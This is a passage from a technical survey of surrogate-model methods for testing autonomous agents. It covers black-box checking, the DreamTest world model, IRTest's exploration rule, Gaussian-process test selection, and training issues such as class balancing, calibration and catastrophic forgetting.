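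Suppose a system behaves like a combination lock, with ten possible inputs and a failure that occurs only after one particular sequence of five. If all wrong sequences produce the same output, any algorithm may have to try all 100,000 sequences to find the failure. This is the sequential version of the scattered condition in Srivastava's bounds, where results from some tests give no information about the others.

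Nobody outside the manufacturer knows an upper bound on the number of states in a driving program, and even the manufacturer may not know a useful one if the program is a neural network with memory. Pellen and colleagues call assumptions of a known bound typically unrealistic and treat black-box checking as a way to find bugs quickly. A confirmed violation is conclusive for the taxi company, but if the loop ends without finding one, the company can't conclude that none exists.

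### Agents that behave randomly

The method above fails if the car sometimes brakes at a warning and sometimes does not. The algorithm would receive contradictory answers to the same query, and no Mealy machine can produce both. The company can infer from the contradiction that the car either behaves randomly or keeps something in memory across restarts, but it needs other evidence to tell which.

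*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) extended the loop to random behaviour. Its surrogate is a Markov decision process, in which a state and an input determine the probabilities of the next states. Each cell of the table now holds counts, such as 27 runs with braking and 3 without, and the algorithm merges two rows if a statistical test finds no clear difference between them.

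The model checker then computes the strategy that makes a given event most likely, where a strategy is a rule for choosing each input based on what has happened so far. The tester runs this strategy on the real system 5,000 times and compares the observed frequency with the predicted probability. With that many runs, the observed frequency lies within 0.025 of the true probability more than 99% of the time. If the observed frequency clearly differs from the predicted probability, the model is refined.

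One of the test systems was a simulated message server that crashes at random. The best possible strategy crashes it within 17 messages with a probability of 0.815, and the strategies the method found averaged 0.808. For a simulated network server, the figures were 0.771 and 0.768.

To reach this accuracy, Shijubo and colleagues allowed between 1.2 million and 15 million steps per benchmark, although the systems had no more than 471 states. They prove that the learned model converges to the true one with probability 1 if the tester keeps sampling all parts of the system, but the proof does not give the number of steps this takes.

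An older method learns from runs that mostly follow the best strategy found so far, with occasional random inputs. It did just as well on the two servers but often got stuck elsewhere. On the larger of two grids that a simulated robot had to cross, its strategies reached the goal with an average probability of 0.07, when 0.67 was possible.

The convergence proof requires that when an input can lead to several next states, their outputs differ, so that the sequence of inputs and outputs always identifies the current state. The two-mode car from the previous section breaks this condition if it picks its mode at random and both modes look the same at first. The method can handle visibly random behaviour, but it is not guaranteed to converge when the car makes a random choice that shows only later.

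### Agents with continuous inputs

A car's pedals have a continuous range of positions, so a table with one column per input is impossible. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) therefore allows only four inputs to a simulated automatic transmission, combining a throttle that is fully open or closed with a brake that is fully pressed or released. It also replaces the exact speed, engine rotation and gear with coarse ranges based on the thresholds in the requirements.

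Even with only four possible inputs at each step, there are about 10¹⁸ input sequences of 30 steps, and random sequences seldom trigger a rare violation. Waga therefore measured how close each run came to a violation. For example, if the speed must stay below 120, a run that peaks at 115 has a margin of 5. When the hypothesis satisfied the requirement, Waga used a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the best sequences so far, to search for runs with ever smaller margins.

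Waga compared this method with Breach, an established tool that searches for violations without learning a model. On average, the new method found at least as many violations as Breach in all twelve sets of requirements. In one set of nine requirements, it found 6.9 violations on average and Breach found 2.6. The comparison was not quite even, because the new method had four hours for that set and Breach had two and a quarter (15 minutes per requirement).

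The clearer advantage is that the new method can reuse one learned machine for many requirements. When Waga increased the number of similar requirements from 2 to 18, the method's average time stayed between 3 and about 4 minutes, while Breach's rose from 3 to 12.

A learned machine is much less reliable for requirements that differ in form from those it was learned for. Waga checked four new requirements against ten machines learned for another set. The machines predicted 34 violations, but only 5 occurred in the simulator. Most of the others were near misses. The machines were accurate in the regions searched for violations and only roughly right elsewhere, so the tester still has to run every predicted violation to check it.

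Most of the time is spent looking for differences between the hypothesis and the system, because each comparison needs a simulator run and model checking needs none. In *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*, Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021) reduced the number of comparisons. When a hypothesis satisfies the requirement, they check it against a stricter one, for example one that requires both of two conditions where the original requires only one. The stricter requirement is easier to violate, so the model checker more often finds a run that exposes an error in the hypothesis. On the same transmission, this made the loop up to 66% faster.

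The drawback of this approach is that it reduces the inputs to four. The surrogate cannot represent a fault that appears only at half throttle, however long the tester runs the loop. The taxi company's car receives camera images, and nobody has a short list of inputs that would keep everything relevant to a crash.

### Imagining an episode

A recurrent world model does not need a short list of possible states and inputs because it represents both as vectors. It learns from recorded runs to predict the next observation from an observation and an action. Once trained, it can generate a whole episode without the simulator by using its own predictions as inputs. According to Xu and colleagues, DreamTest is the first method to use such a model as a surrogate for testing agents that learn by trial and error.

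DreamTest scores a scenario in five steps.

1. One network turns the scenario into an initial state. Part of this state is a random draw, so the same scenario can lead to different imagined episodes.
2. From the current state, DreamTest predicts what the agent will do, for example how far it will turn the steering wheel. It learned to imitate the agent from the actions in the log and does not run the agent itself.
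3. The network computes the next state from the old state, the predicted action and the scenario. The scenario enters at every step so that a bend in the road, for instance, still has an effect when the imagined car reaches it.
4. At each step t, two further outputs give the probability d_t that the episode ends there, if it has lasted that long, and the probability y_t that it ends in failure.
5. The imagined episode stops when it has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit. DreamTest repeats the process K times and averages the results.

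The score for one imagined episode weights each failure prediction by the probability that the episode ends at that step:

score = Σ y_t · d_t · (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − d_{t−1})

Suppose an imagined parking manoeuvre lasts at most three steps. It ends at the first step with probability 0.1, where the failure prediction is 0.9. If it continues, it ends at the second step with probability 0.5, where the failure prediction is 0.2. The remaining probability, 0.45, goes to the third step, where the failure prediction is 0.1. The score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.225. A rule that took the highest failure prediction would return 0.9, although the episode has only a 0.1 probability of ending at that step.

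The weighting matters a lot in practice. On the parking agent, the full score ranked failures with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.156, compared with 0.039 for the highest prediction alone. Averaging over several imagined episodes helped most for the driving agent, raising the area from 0.283 with a single episode to 0.393.

### Ranking failures and finding new ones

Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five surrogates that predict failure directly from the scenario, including the classifier from INDAGO. The table shows the strongest competitor in each case. The ranking scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, measured with labels from the finished agent. The failure counts are averages over ten repetitions of 50 tests. For these counts, each surrogate was an average of ten trained models, paired with the search algorithm that suited it best.

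| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving (DonkeyCar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score, DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| Ranking score, best competitor | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| Ranking score expected by chance | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.128 |
| New failures in 50 tests, DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| New failures in 50 tests, best competitor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

DreamTest had the highest average in all six comparisons, and its lead was statistically significant in all but the two on the humanoid. Random testing found less than one new failure in 50 tests of the parking and driving agents, so even the weaker surrogates saved many runs.

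On the parking agent, DreamTest's ranking score was almost twice that of the best competitor, but it found only 29% more failures. For the driving agent, the search algorithm mattered more than the surrogate. DreamTest found 12.2 new failures when it ranked fresh random scenarios, but only 3.8 when a genetic algorithm started from recorded failures. With the genetic algorithm, 33 of about 37 failures were exact copies of recorded ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the accurate scores kept the search close to the recorded failures.

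A tiny change to a known crash also counts as a new failure, because a failing scenario is considered new if any of its numbers differs from every recorded failure in the first four decimal places. Xu and colleagues therefore grouped the failures by how the agent moved. DreamTest usually covered more groups than its competitors, though not with the genetic algorithm on the driving agent.

The DreamTest experiments also included scenarios outside the range of the training data, such as cars that start further from the parking slot. DreamTest had the highest average ranking score on all five test sets, with a lead of up to 145%. Its lead over the strongest competitor was not significant for parking slots absent from training or for the most extreme humanoid postures.

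The imagined episodes are rather inaccurate. After 30 steps, the error in the driving agent's imagined path was 0.55 in standardised units, compared with 0.60 for always guessing the average path in the training data. For the humanoid, the figures were 0.48 and 0.53. The scores can still rank scenarios well, because DreamTest only has to put likely failures near the top, and running them in the simulator shows whether they are real.

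That division of labour matters because other researchers use world models in place of the simulator. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on robots that handle objects, in two simulated environments and with a physical humanoid robot. It examined whether the models reproduce how a robot fails, at which stage of the task, and which changes to the scene turn a success into a failure, and it found substantial gaps. When a model's predictions are taken as the final test results, leaving out failures makes a robot look ready for use. DreamTest never counts an imagined failure as a result, so the same gaps would lead to wasted tests and missed scenarios, but no false reports of failure.

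### Does a world model recover the agent's hidden state?

DreamTest's state summarises the imagined episode, and the experiments do not show that it captures anything hidden in the agent. Xu and colleagues describe their agents as choosing each action from the current observation alone, which would leave no memory or mode for a surrogate to recover. The gains for the parking and driving agents instead show that it helps to predict how an episode unfolds.

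An agent with hidden modes would also cause a problem that more training cannot solve. DreamTest predicts from the scenario alone, so its score for the taxi company's two-mode car can at best equal the mixed probability f*(s). To tell the modes apart, the surrogate would need observations of the car's behaviour.

In principle, a tester could have the network infer its state from the first seconds of a real run, as it does from recorded observations during training, and then predict the rest of the run. This would combine the observation window from the previous section with a longer forecast. DreamTest does not do this, and its experiments provide no evidence of how well it would work.

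The evidence that hidden states can be inferred is stronger for black-box checking. Protocol software has internal states that no single output reveals, and the learned state machines captured enough of them to expose real violations.

### Logs and stale labels

DreamTest needs the manufacturer's step-by-step training log, which an outside tester often lacks. The logs in the experiments contained about 5,100 to 12,000 episodes. DreamTest also trains its surrogate only once and has no step for updating it with the outcomes of new tests.

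Some of the log's labels are also out of date by the time the agent is finished. In the re-runs by Xu and colleagues, about 2% of the labels changed for the parking agent, 8% for the humanoid and 10% for the driving agent. These percentages understate the problem because most labels are passes, and a tester cares mainly about failures. About six in ten recorded failures became passes for the parking agent and the humanoid, and nearly four in ten did for the driving agent.

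Many scenarios recorded as failures will pass on the next run, either because the agent has improved or because the result changed by chance. In either case, a tester who starts from recorded failures still needs to run new tests.

The DreamTest surrogate learned from the old labels but, relative to chance, ranked scenarios at least about as well on the new ones. Its ranking score for the driving agent was about 3.4 times the chance level on old labels and 3.3 times on new ones. For the humanoid it was three times the chance level on both, and for the parking agent the ratio rose from six to more than eight. Old failures apparently still indicate which regions are difficult, even when the individual scenarios now pass. This may not hold after a large software update, which could move the difficult regions.

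### Where each method fits

The requirements of the methods differ so much that a tester will seldom have a free choice:

| | Black-box checking | Black-box checking for random systems | Recurrent world model (DreamTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | Not allowed | Allowed if the outputs identify the next state | Allowed |
| Resets | Before every query | Before every run | None for training, since it uses a log |
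| Inputs in the experiments | Up to about 200 symbols | 2 to 12 symbols | Scenarios of 24 or 47 numbers |
| Data in the experiments | A few hundred to over a million queries | 1.2 to 15 million steps | About 5,100 to 12,000 logged episodes |
| What the tester must supply | A formal requirement | A formal requirement | A log with every step and a pass or fail for each episode |

The taxi company could use black-box checking for a small component with few inputs, such as the logic that decides when the emergency brake takes over. It would need a test version that it can restart thousands of times and feed artificial readings. The whole car's inputs are too varied for this method, so a world model is the more plausible choice there.

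Without the manufacturer's log, the company could record its own in a simulator. At thirty seconds per run, it would take 42 hours to produce as many episodes as the parking log contains. Because the finished parking agent fails in 1.4% of episodes, the new log would include about 70 failures, compared with 132 in the original. A surrogate agent could supply more failures with fewer resources, but the surrogate model would then learn to imitate that agent's actions, and the company would have to correct the model with results from the car.

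## Choosing the next test

A surrogate can score thousands of scenarios in the time one test takes, but the tester still has to choose which to run. Running those with the highest predicted failure probability finds many failures, but the tester learns only about regions that the surrogate already rated as dangerous.

Suppose the taxi company's surrogate gives high scores to close cut-ins and low scores to distant ones. If the company runs only close cut-ins, each correction will make the surrogate more accurate about close cut-ins. But if the car also crashes when a much slower vehicle cuts in sixty metres ahead, no test will reveal it, and the score for that scenario will stay low. *An Active Learning Framework for Constructing High-fidelity Mobility Maps* (2020) describes this as sampling bias, in which a learner may never correct its errors about a region because it never runs a test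 there.

The remedy is exploration, which means running some tests where the surrogate predicts no failure. Most of these tests will pass, so the tester will find fewer failures in the short run.

### What a tester misses by following the predictions

Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, measured both sides of this trade-off on a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The network is a black box that seldom fails, though it is not a decision-making agent. Moss trained a classifier to predict which of 10,000 images the network would misread. The classifier flagged 627 images, and the network misread 153 (24%) of them. The network misread only about 7% of all images, so a tester who ran only the flagged ones would find failures more than three times as fast as by random choice. But that tester would miss 524 of the 677 misread images, or 77%.

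Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, compared several acquisition rules on an artificial system with two input variables. The system fails in two separate square regions, one of which is less likely to come up in use. Each rule had 90 tests, and the results are averages over five repetitions:

| Acquisition rule | Tests that ended in failure | Error in the estimated failure rate |
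|---|---|---|
| Run the scenarios with the most uncertain predictions | 4% | 4% |
| Run scenarios on the predicted edge of a failure region | 41% | 94% |
| Run scenarios predicted to fail | 71% | 22% |
| Give each of these rules a third of the tests | 30% | 4% |

Running only tests predicted to fail found the most failures but gave a poor estimate of the failure rate. Following the edges gave an even worse estimate, because without exploration this rule can concentrate its tests on a single failure region. The combined rule estimated the failure rate about as well as pure exploration and found about seven times as many failures.

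The best balance between trying new scenarios and searching near known failures depends on the agent. Xu and colleagues combined their DreamTest surrogate with three ways of choosing tests. Ranking scores 3,000 new random scenarios and runs the top 50, while hill climbing and a genetic algorithm both start from recorded failures. For the parking agent, hill climbing found 14.5 new failures in 50 tests, the genetic algorithm 10.1 and ranking 6.6. For the driving agent, ranking found 12.2, hill climbing 4.7 and the genetic algorithm 3.8. The parking agent apparently has many undiscovered failures close to the known ones, but a tester could not have known that beforehand.

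### Adding uncertainty to the rule

In their 2020 cut-in study, Feng and colleagues chose tests using a Gaussian process that modeled the gap between the surrogate agent and the real car, rather than the car itself. If the surrogate matches the car well, the gap is zero almost everywhere and there is little left to learn.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown gap in each scenario as a random variable with a bell-shaped distribution, and assumes that similar scenarios have similar gaps. After some tests, it gives every untested scenario an estimated gap and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near tested scenarios and large far from them.

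The method works as follows.

1. The tester runs 50 initial scenarios. About half come from the library built on the surrogate agent, and the rest are random draws from outside it.
2. A classifier estimates, for every scenario, the probability that the gap differs from zero. Separate Gaussian processes then model the scenarios with a gap and those without one, and the method averages their estimates according to that probability. An ordinary Gaussian process was much less accurate here because it assumes smooth changes, whereas the gap jumps wherever one car crashes and the other just avoids it.
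3. The tester adds the estimated gap to the surrogate's prediction. If the surrogate agent never crashes in a scenario and the classifier gives a gap there a probability of at most 0.7, the prediction stays at zero. Without this exception, the Gaussian process would assign a small crash probability to a huge number of harmless scenarios.
4. The acquisition rule picks the next scenario, the tester runs it, and the process returns to step 2. Feng and colleagues did this 50 times.

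The main part of the acquisition rule is the score

(p(s)² / q(s)) · (estimated gap² + standard deviation²)

Here q(s) is the probability that the updated library would select scenario s. The score approximates how much an error in s adds to the variance of the final accident-rate estimate. It is high for scenarios that are common on the road, rarely selected by the library and poorly understood. Feng and colleagues add a second term for scenarios where the classifier is unsure whether there is a gap.

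Suppose two cut-ins are equally common and equally likely to be selected. The first has an estimated gap of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the second has an estimated gap of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second factor of the score is 0.09 + 0.0025 = 0.0925 for the first cut-in and 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 for the second cut-in. The tester runs the second cut-in because its true gap could be large, even though its estimated gap is smaller.

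The rule excludes scenarios that step 3 left at zero, even when the classifier puts the probability of a gap above 50%. The tester occasionally draws one of these scenarios at random to catch surprises.

The cut-in was the only driving case in the study. After 50 adaptive tests, the gap between the corrected surrogate and the car had almost disappeared, and the calculations took 48 seconds in total. This is how the method reached the average of 121 tests reported earlier, with a standard deviation of about 18 across repetitions.

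Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, later used a Gaussian process on a similar cut-in problem without a surrogate agent. They recorded the smallest distance between the two vehicles in each test, which carries more information than a pass or a fail. For each possible test, their rule calculates how much the result would reduce uncertainty about the accident rate. After 83 tests, the first 16 of them random, the estimate was within 10% of the true rate in at least 70% of repetitions. Gong and colleagues calculate that the 2020 method needs 121 tests for similar accuracy. The comparison is rough, because the two studies tested different cars and defined an accident differently.

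The rule can also choose between an accurate simulator and a coarser one that needs less computation. In a variant of the problem with a wider definition of an accident, this reduced the total computation from the equivalent of 82 runs of the accurate simulator to about 40. The coarsest simulator was an exception because it showed crashes that did not happen in the accurate one.

### Why Gaussian processes struggle with many variables

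All these driving results come from scenarios with two variables. Feng and colleagues describe scenarios with many variables as an open problem, and their method is hard to extend to such scenarios for at least three reasons.

The first is computing time. Fitting a standard Gaussian process to n tests requires inverting an n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³, as Moss and colleagues note. Inverting the matrix for IRTest's budget of 150,000 tests would take about 3.4 billion times as long as inverting the matrix for 100 tests. Approximations can reduce this time.

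They do not help with the second problem, which is that tests say less about their neighbours when there are more variables. In the study of 2020, the assumed correlation between the gaps in two scenarios is

exp(−½ Σ (difference in variable d / λ_d)²)

where λ_d is the distance over which variable d matters. Suppose two scenarios differ by half of λ_d in every variable. With two variables, the correlation is 0.78, so a test of one scenario says a lot about the other. With 60 variables, as in IRTest's chase game, it is about 0.0006. Unless most variables hardly matter, almost every untested scenario then looks equally uncertain, and the standard deviation no longer helps the tester to choose.

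Feng and colleagues calculated the score of every eligible scenario to find the highest. This is easy with 3,420 scenarios but impossible with 10⁶⁰.

Rare failures make all of this worse, because the tester needs many tests to see even one. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* that existing methods for choosing scenarios adaptively could not handle many variables. They left that problem unsolved and instead adapted how they evaluated the results after testing.

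### IRTest's rule

IRTest uses a neural network as its surrogate, which can handle 60 variables and 150,000 tests. Yang and colleagues combine it with a very simple acquisition rule. The tester first chooses a threshold, such as 0.5. All scenarios with a prediction above it form the critical set. For each test, the tester then does one of two things:

- With probability ε, the exploration share, the tester draws a scenario from the everyday distribution p and runs it, whatever the surrogate predicts.
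- Otherwise, the tester keeps drawing scenarios from p until one falls into the critical set, and runs that one.

Let c be the probability that an everyday scenario falls into the critical set. Discarding all draws outside the set leaves the scenarios inside it in their everyday proportions, so each has probability p(s)/c. The probability of testing scenario s is therefore

q(s) = ε p(s) + (1 − ε) p(s)/c  if s is in the critical set

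q(s) = ε p(s)  if it is not

Tests chosen this way contain far too many critical scenarios. To correct for this, the tester can give each result the importance weight p(s)/q(s). Since p(s) appears in every term of q(s), it cancels:

weight inside the critical set = 1 / (ε + (1 − ε)/c)

weight outside = 1/ε

The tester therefore only needs to draw scenarios from p and count how many fall into the critical set. This avoids calculating p(s), which would be difficult for scenarios with 60 variables.

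Suppose ε = 0.2 and the critical set contains 1% of everyday scenarios. The targeted tests, which are 80% of all tests, all fall into the critical set. 1% of the random tests also fall into it, so it receives 80.2% of all tests. Each of these results has a weight of 1/(0.2 + 0.8/0.01) = 1/80.2, or about 0.0125. The other 19.8% each have a weight of 5. The average weight is 0.802 × 0.0125 + 0.198 × 5 = 1, as it should be.

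One result outside the critical set thus counts as much as 401 results inside it, which makes failure-rate estimates sensitive to a few surprising crashes. With ε = 0, the tester never runs anything outside the critical set, and weighting can't make up for the missing results. The critical set also changes whenever the tester corrects the surrogate, so the tester has to record which set each test used.

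In this example, finding each targeted test takes 100 draws on average. This takes little compute because the surrogate only scores the draws. Raising the threshold shrinks the critical set, so the search takes more draws.

### A rule without uncertainty

Yang and colleagues call their rule a Bayesian optimisation strategy. In Bayesian optimisation, the surrogate normally gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, and the acquisition rule uses both. A common version picks the scenario with the highest value of

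prediction + λ · standard deviation

where a larger λ means more exploration. IRTest's network outputs only a prediction, and its rule contains no measure of uncertainty. A low score can mean that the agent has passed a thousand tests in a region or that nobody has ever tested there, and the rule treats both regions in the same way. It is closer to what computer scientists call an epsilon-greedy rule, which follows the current best guess except for a fixed share of random choices.

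One of the rules that Moss and colleagues combined includes the uncertainty term missing from IRTest's rule. It also draws everyday scenarios from a predicted failure region, but a scenario belongs to the region if its prediction plus 0.1 standard deviations is at least 0.5. A scenario with a prediction of 0.45 qualifies if its standard deviation is 0.6, since 0.45 + 0.06 = 0.51, but not if its standard deviation is 0.2, since the sum is then only 0.47. IRTest's rule would exclude the scenario in both cases.

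A tester could estimate the uncertainty of a neural network surrogate by training several networks and checking where their predictions disagree. Xu and colleagues trained ten models for each surrogate but only averaged their predictions. With a single DreamTest model, the best search found 10.2 new failures for the parking agent, 12.7 for the humanoid and 7.7 for the driving agent, 30% to 41% fewer than with the averaged models. Their experiments do not show whether choosing tests by disagreement would find even more failures.

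### How much exploration helps

Yang and colleagues ran IRTest with five exploration shares on three simulated tasks, continuing to train the surrogate on the chosen tests. The table shows the surrogate's average precision and its recall at a threshold of 0.5, both measured on 200,000 separate scenarios after 150,000 tests:

| Exploration share ε | Chase game: average precision | Recall | Landmark game: average precision | Recall | Walking robot: average precision | Recall |
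|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0.081 | 0.555 | 0.119 | 0.368 | 0.182 | 0.411 |
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.100 | 0.580 | 0.396 | 0.201 | 0.045 |
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.583 | 0.435 | 0.259 | 0.158 |
| 0.2 | 0.156 | 0.240 | 0.592 | 0.514 | 0.267 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.422 | 0.587 | 0.671 | 0.245 | 0.447 |
| 0.7 | 0.140 | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.701 | 0.231 | 0.531 |

Without exploration, the average precision of the walking robot's surrogate rose from 0.182 to 0.233 after 25,000 tests, then fell to 0.201 by the end. Recall dropped from 0.411 to 0.045. With ε = 0, the rule cannot select scenarios below the threshold, and by the end these included more than 95% of the robot's failures.

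In the landmark game, by contrast, average precision was only slightly lower without exploration (0.580) than with ε = 0.2 (0.592). Perhaps the first surrogate already flagged some scenarios in every large failure region, but Yang and colleagues did not test this. They report one number per setting and no spread between repeated runs, so a difference this small may be due to chance.

Exploration can increase the number of failures found, even in the short run. The surrogate's precision is the share of targeted tests that fail. For the walking robot, precision at the end was 0.303 without exploration and 0.451 with ε = 0.05. A tester would then have found about 30 failures per hundred tests without exploration and 43 with it, even though 5 of those hundred tests were random. In the chase game, exploration improved the surrogate but would have reduced the failures found per hundred tests from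 about 35 to 30 with ε = 0.05 and to 20 with ε = 0.2.

The threshold is another way to control exploration, since a lower one enlarges the critical set. These are the final results for the landmark game with ε = 0.2:

| Threshold | Average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.583 | 0.174 | 0.881 |
| 0.3 | 0.594 | 0.338 | 0.777 |
| 0.5 | 0.592 | 0.639 | 0.514 |
| 0.7 | 0.493 | 0.936 | 0.141 |

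At a threshold of 0.7, almost every targeted test found a failure, but the surrogate became clearly worse at ranking scenarios. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 produced equally good rankings. A tester who mainly wants to find many failures would prefer 0.5, and one who wants to miss as few as possible would prefer 0.3.

Yang and colleagues recommend ε = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, the best of the tested settings for the chase game and the walking robot. In the landmark game, ε = 0.05 with a threshold of 0.3 was slightly better, at 0.599. For the version of IRTest that changes only the proportions in its mix of surrogates, they recommend an exploration share of 0.05. All these settings come from experiments with 150,000 tests, but a taxi company with 50 track tests would choose only two or three of them at random at ε = 0.05.

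### Does any exploration share find every failure?

Yang and colleagues state that their rule guarantees 100% coverage of the failure states with probability one, because it always draws some tests from p. This is true only as the number of tests goes to infinity, and only for regions rather than single scenarios. When the variables are continuous, any particular scenario has probability zero, and no number of random draws will cover all of them. The rule also cannot reach regions that are missing from p, for instance because they never occurred in the recorded traffic.

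With a finite budget, it matters how many tests it takes to reach a failure region. Suppose the surrogate wrongly gives low scores to a whole failure region, and everyday scenarios fall into this region with probability r. Only exploratory tests can reach it, so each test does so with probability εr, and the first hit takes 1/(εr) tests on average. Purely random testing takes 1/r. With ε = 0.05, IRTest therefore needs 20 times as many tests as random testing, on average, to reach such a region.

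If the region contains one in 10,000 everyday scenarios, the first hit takes 10,000 tests on average with random testing, 50,000 with ε = 0.2 and 200,000 with ε = 0.05. Within IRTest's budget, the chance of a hit is 95% with ε = 0.2, as calculated earlier, but 53% with ε = 0.05. If the agent fails in 40% of runs in that region, the chance of seeing a failure is 70% with ε = 0.2 and 26% with ε = 0.05.

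Random draws from p also explore slowly, because they mostly repeat common scenarios. In the cut-in study, Feng and colleagues instead gave every scenario outside the library the same chance of being drawn in the initial tests. With about 3,000 such scenarios, one that occurs once in a million cut-ins then comes up about once in 3,000 exploratory draws. This works on a small grid, but with 60 variables, most scenarios drawn this way would never occur in use.

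Moss and colleagues use a compromise exploration rule that multiplies the surrogate's uncertainty by p(s) raised to a power that shrinks as testing goes on. In the simplest version, the power is 1/t in round t. In the first round, a scenario that is a thousand times rarer than another must be a thousand times as uncertain to be chosen over it. By the tenth round, it needs to be only about twice as uncertain, since 1000^(1/10) is about 2.

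They combined this rule with the other two to test a simulated agent that must estimate its position from noisy observations and then stop at a target. In one version, where failure meant never stopping, the agent failed in about 9% of their tests, compared with 0.041% of random ones, but the scenarios had only one variable.

*Active Learning for Skewed Data Sets* (2020) describes an exploration method that needs no uncertainty estimate from the surrogate. The method scores each untested point by how close it is to points already tested, and picks those with the lowest scores. A tester could use this with IRTest's network, but would first have to define how to measure similarity between scenarios that are each described by 60 numbers. If the measure weights all 60 equally, two scenarios with nearly identical dangers may be rated as far apart because of an obstacle that plays no part in either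 danger.

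## Updating by fine-tuning the surrogate's network

A tester who can run many tests corrects the surrogate by fine-tuning it, which means training its network further on results from the agent under test.

### The algorithm

IRTest's surrogate is a small neural network with four hidden layers of 256 units each. For the two team games, it has about 213,000 weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it scores a scenario. Yang and colleagues train and update it as follows.

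1. They use three fifths of the labelled scenarios from the surrogate agent as training data, which makes 600,000 for each team game and 300,000 for the walking robot.
2. They train the network for 100 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The network processes the data in small batches and adjusts its weights after each one. Every batch contains as many failures as passes.
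3. They run 5,000 tests on the agent under test and add each scenario and its outcome to a growing set of results.
4. They train the network for two epochs on this whole set, including the results of earlier rounds, and return to step 3.

A budget of 150,000 tests allows 30 rounds. Results from the first round are used in all 30, for a total of 60 epochs, while results from the last round are used for only two epochs. The surrogate agent's data are not used after step 2, so they influence the final surrogate only through the initial weights for fine-tuning.

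### Balancing failures and passes

Training reduces the average error over a batch. If an agent fails once in 10,000 scenarios and each batch holds 256, only about one batch in 39 contains a failure, so the network can keep its average error tiny by scoring every scenario close to zero. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, warn that such extreme imbalance biases a classifier towards passes. If batches instead hold equal numbers of passes and failures, a network that always predicts a pass is wrong half the time.

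Balancing has drawbacks too. According to Bai and colleagues, repeating the few failures can lead a network to memorise them, and leaving out passes discards information. Their predictor therefore combines a branch that learns from balanced batches with one that learns from random batches. They tested it on a simulated lunar lander and a two-legged walker.

It is less clear how much balancing improves the ranking. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared balanced and unbalanced training on five public datasets. Repeating failures until they equaled passes in number raised the average area under the precision–recall curve only from 0.606 to 0.610, and discarding passes lowered it to 0.585. But Liu used decision-tree models, which are not trained in small batches, and no dataset had more than about 70 passes per failure. Balancing may matter more for a neural network and rarer failures,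 but Yang and colleagues report no results without balancing.

### Why the scores stop being probabilities

A surrogate is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 30% of the scenarios with a score of 0.3 end in failure. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) explains that balancing destroys this property.

Suppose the surrogate agent fails in 1,000 of a million scenarios. To balance the data, the tester keeps all the failures and one in 999 passes. The million scenarios include 1,000 close cut-ins, 20 of which ended in a failure:

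| | Failures | Passes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-ins in the original data | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Close cut-ins after balancing | 20 | about 1 | 95% |

A network that fits the balanced data perfectly gives these cut-ins a score of 0.95, although the surrogate agent fails in only 2% of them. IRTest balances each batch instead of the whole dataset, but this produces the same proportions and scores.

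If π₀ is the share of passes that the tester keeps and γ is the score, the true probability is

γπ₀ / (1 − γ + γπ₀)

With π₀ = 1/999, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.02 again, and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.001, the agent's average failure rate. A threshold of 0.5 therefore selects scenarios that are more dangerous than average, even if the agent nearly always passes them.

The formula doesn't change the order of the scenarios, so average precision stays the same and the tester can choose tests without it. But averaging the uncorrected scores to estimate the failure rate μ gives an estimate that is far too high.

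The formula is exact only if the network fits the balanced data perfectly. The alternative is to fit a curve that maps scores to the failure rates observed in ordinary random tests. For models that Liu had balanced with synthetic failures, such a curve reduced the average gap between score and observed frequency from 0.061 to 0.021. Platt scaling, an S-shaped curve, is the usual choice. Phelps and colleagues prove that it cannot correct a network that fits the balanced data perfectly, and recommend a more flexible curve. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a 2026 review of balancing methods, points out that a tester can avoid the problem by lowering the threshold of a model trained without balancing, which raises recall just as balancing does without distorting the probabilities.

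### Catastrophic forgetting

A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training on new data can destroy what it learned from old data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the taxi company's first surrogate correctly rates both close cut-ins and sudden stops at junctions as dangerous. If most of the next 5,000 tests are cut-ins, fine-tuning will adjust the weights to predict cut-ins better. This may also lower the danger scores for sudden stops at junctions, even though no test has shown that the car handles them well.

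Some forgetting is desirable because part of what the network learned is true only of the surrogate agent, but the tester doesn't know beforehand which part.

There are three standard kinds of remedy:

- Replay mixes old training examples into the new data.
- Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old data. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds the penalty λ Σ F_j (θ_j − θ_j,old)² to the training error. F_j estimates how strongly weight θ_j affects the old predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
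- Parameter isolation reserves some weights for the old data and lets training change only the others.

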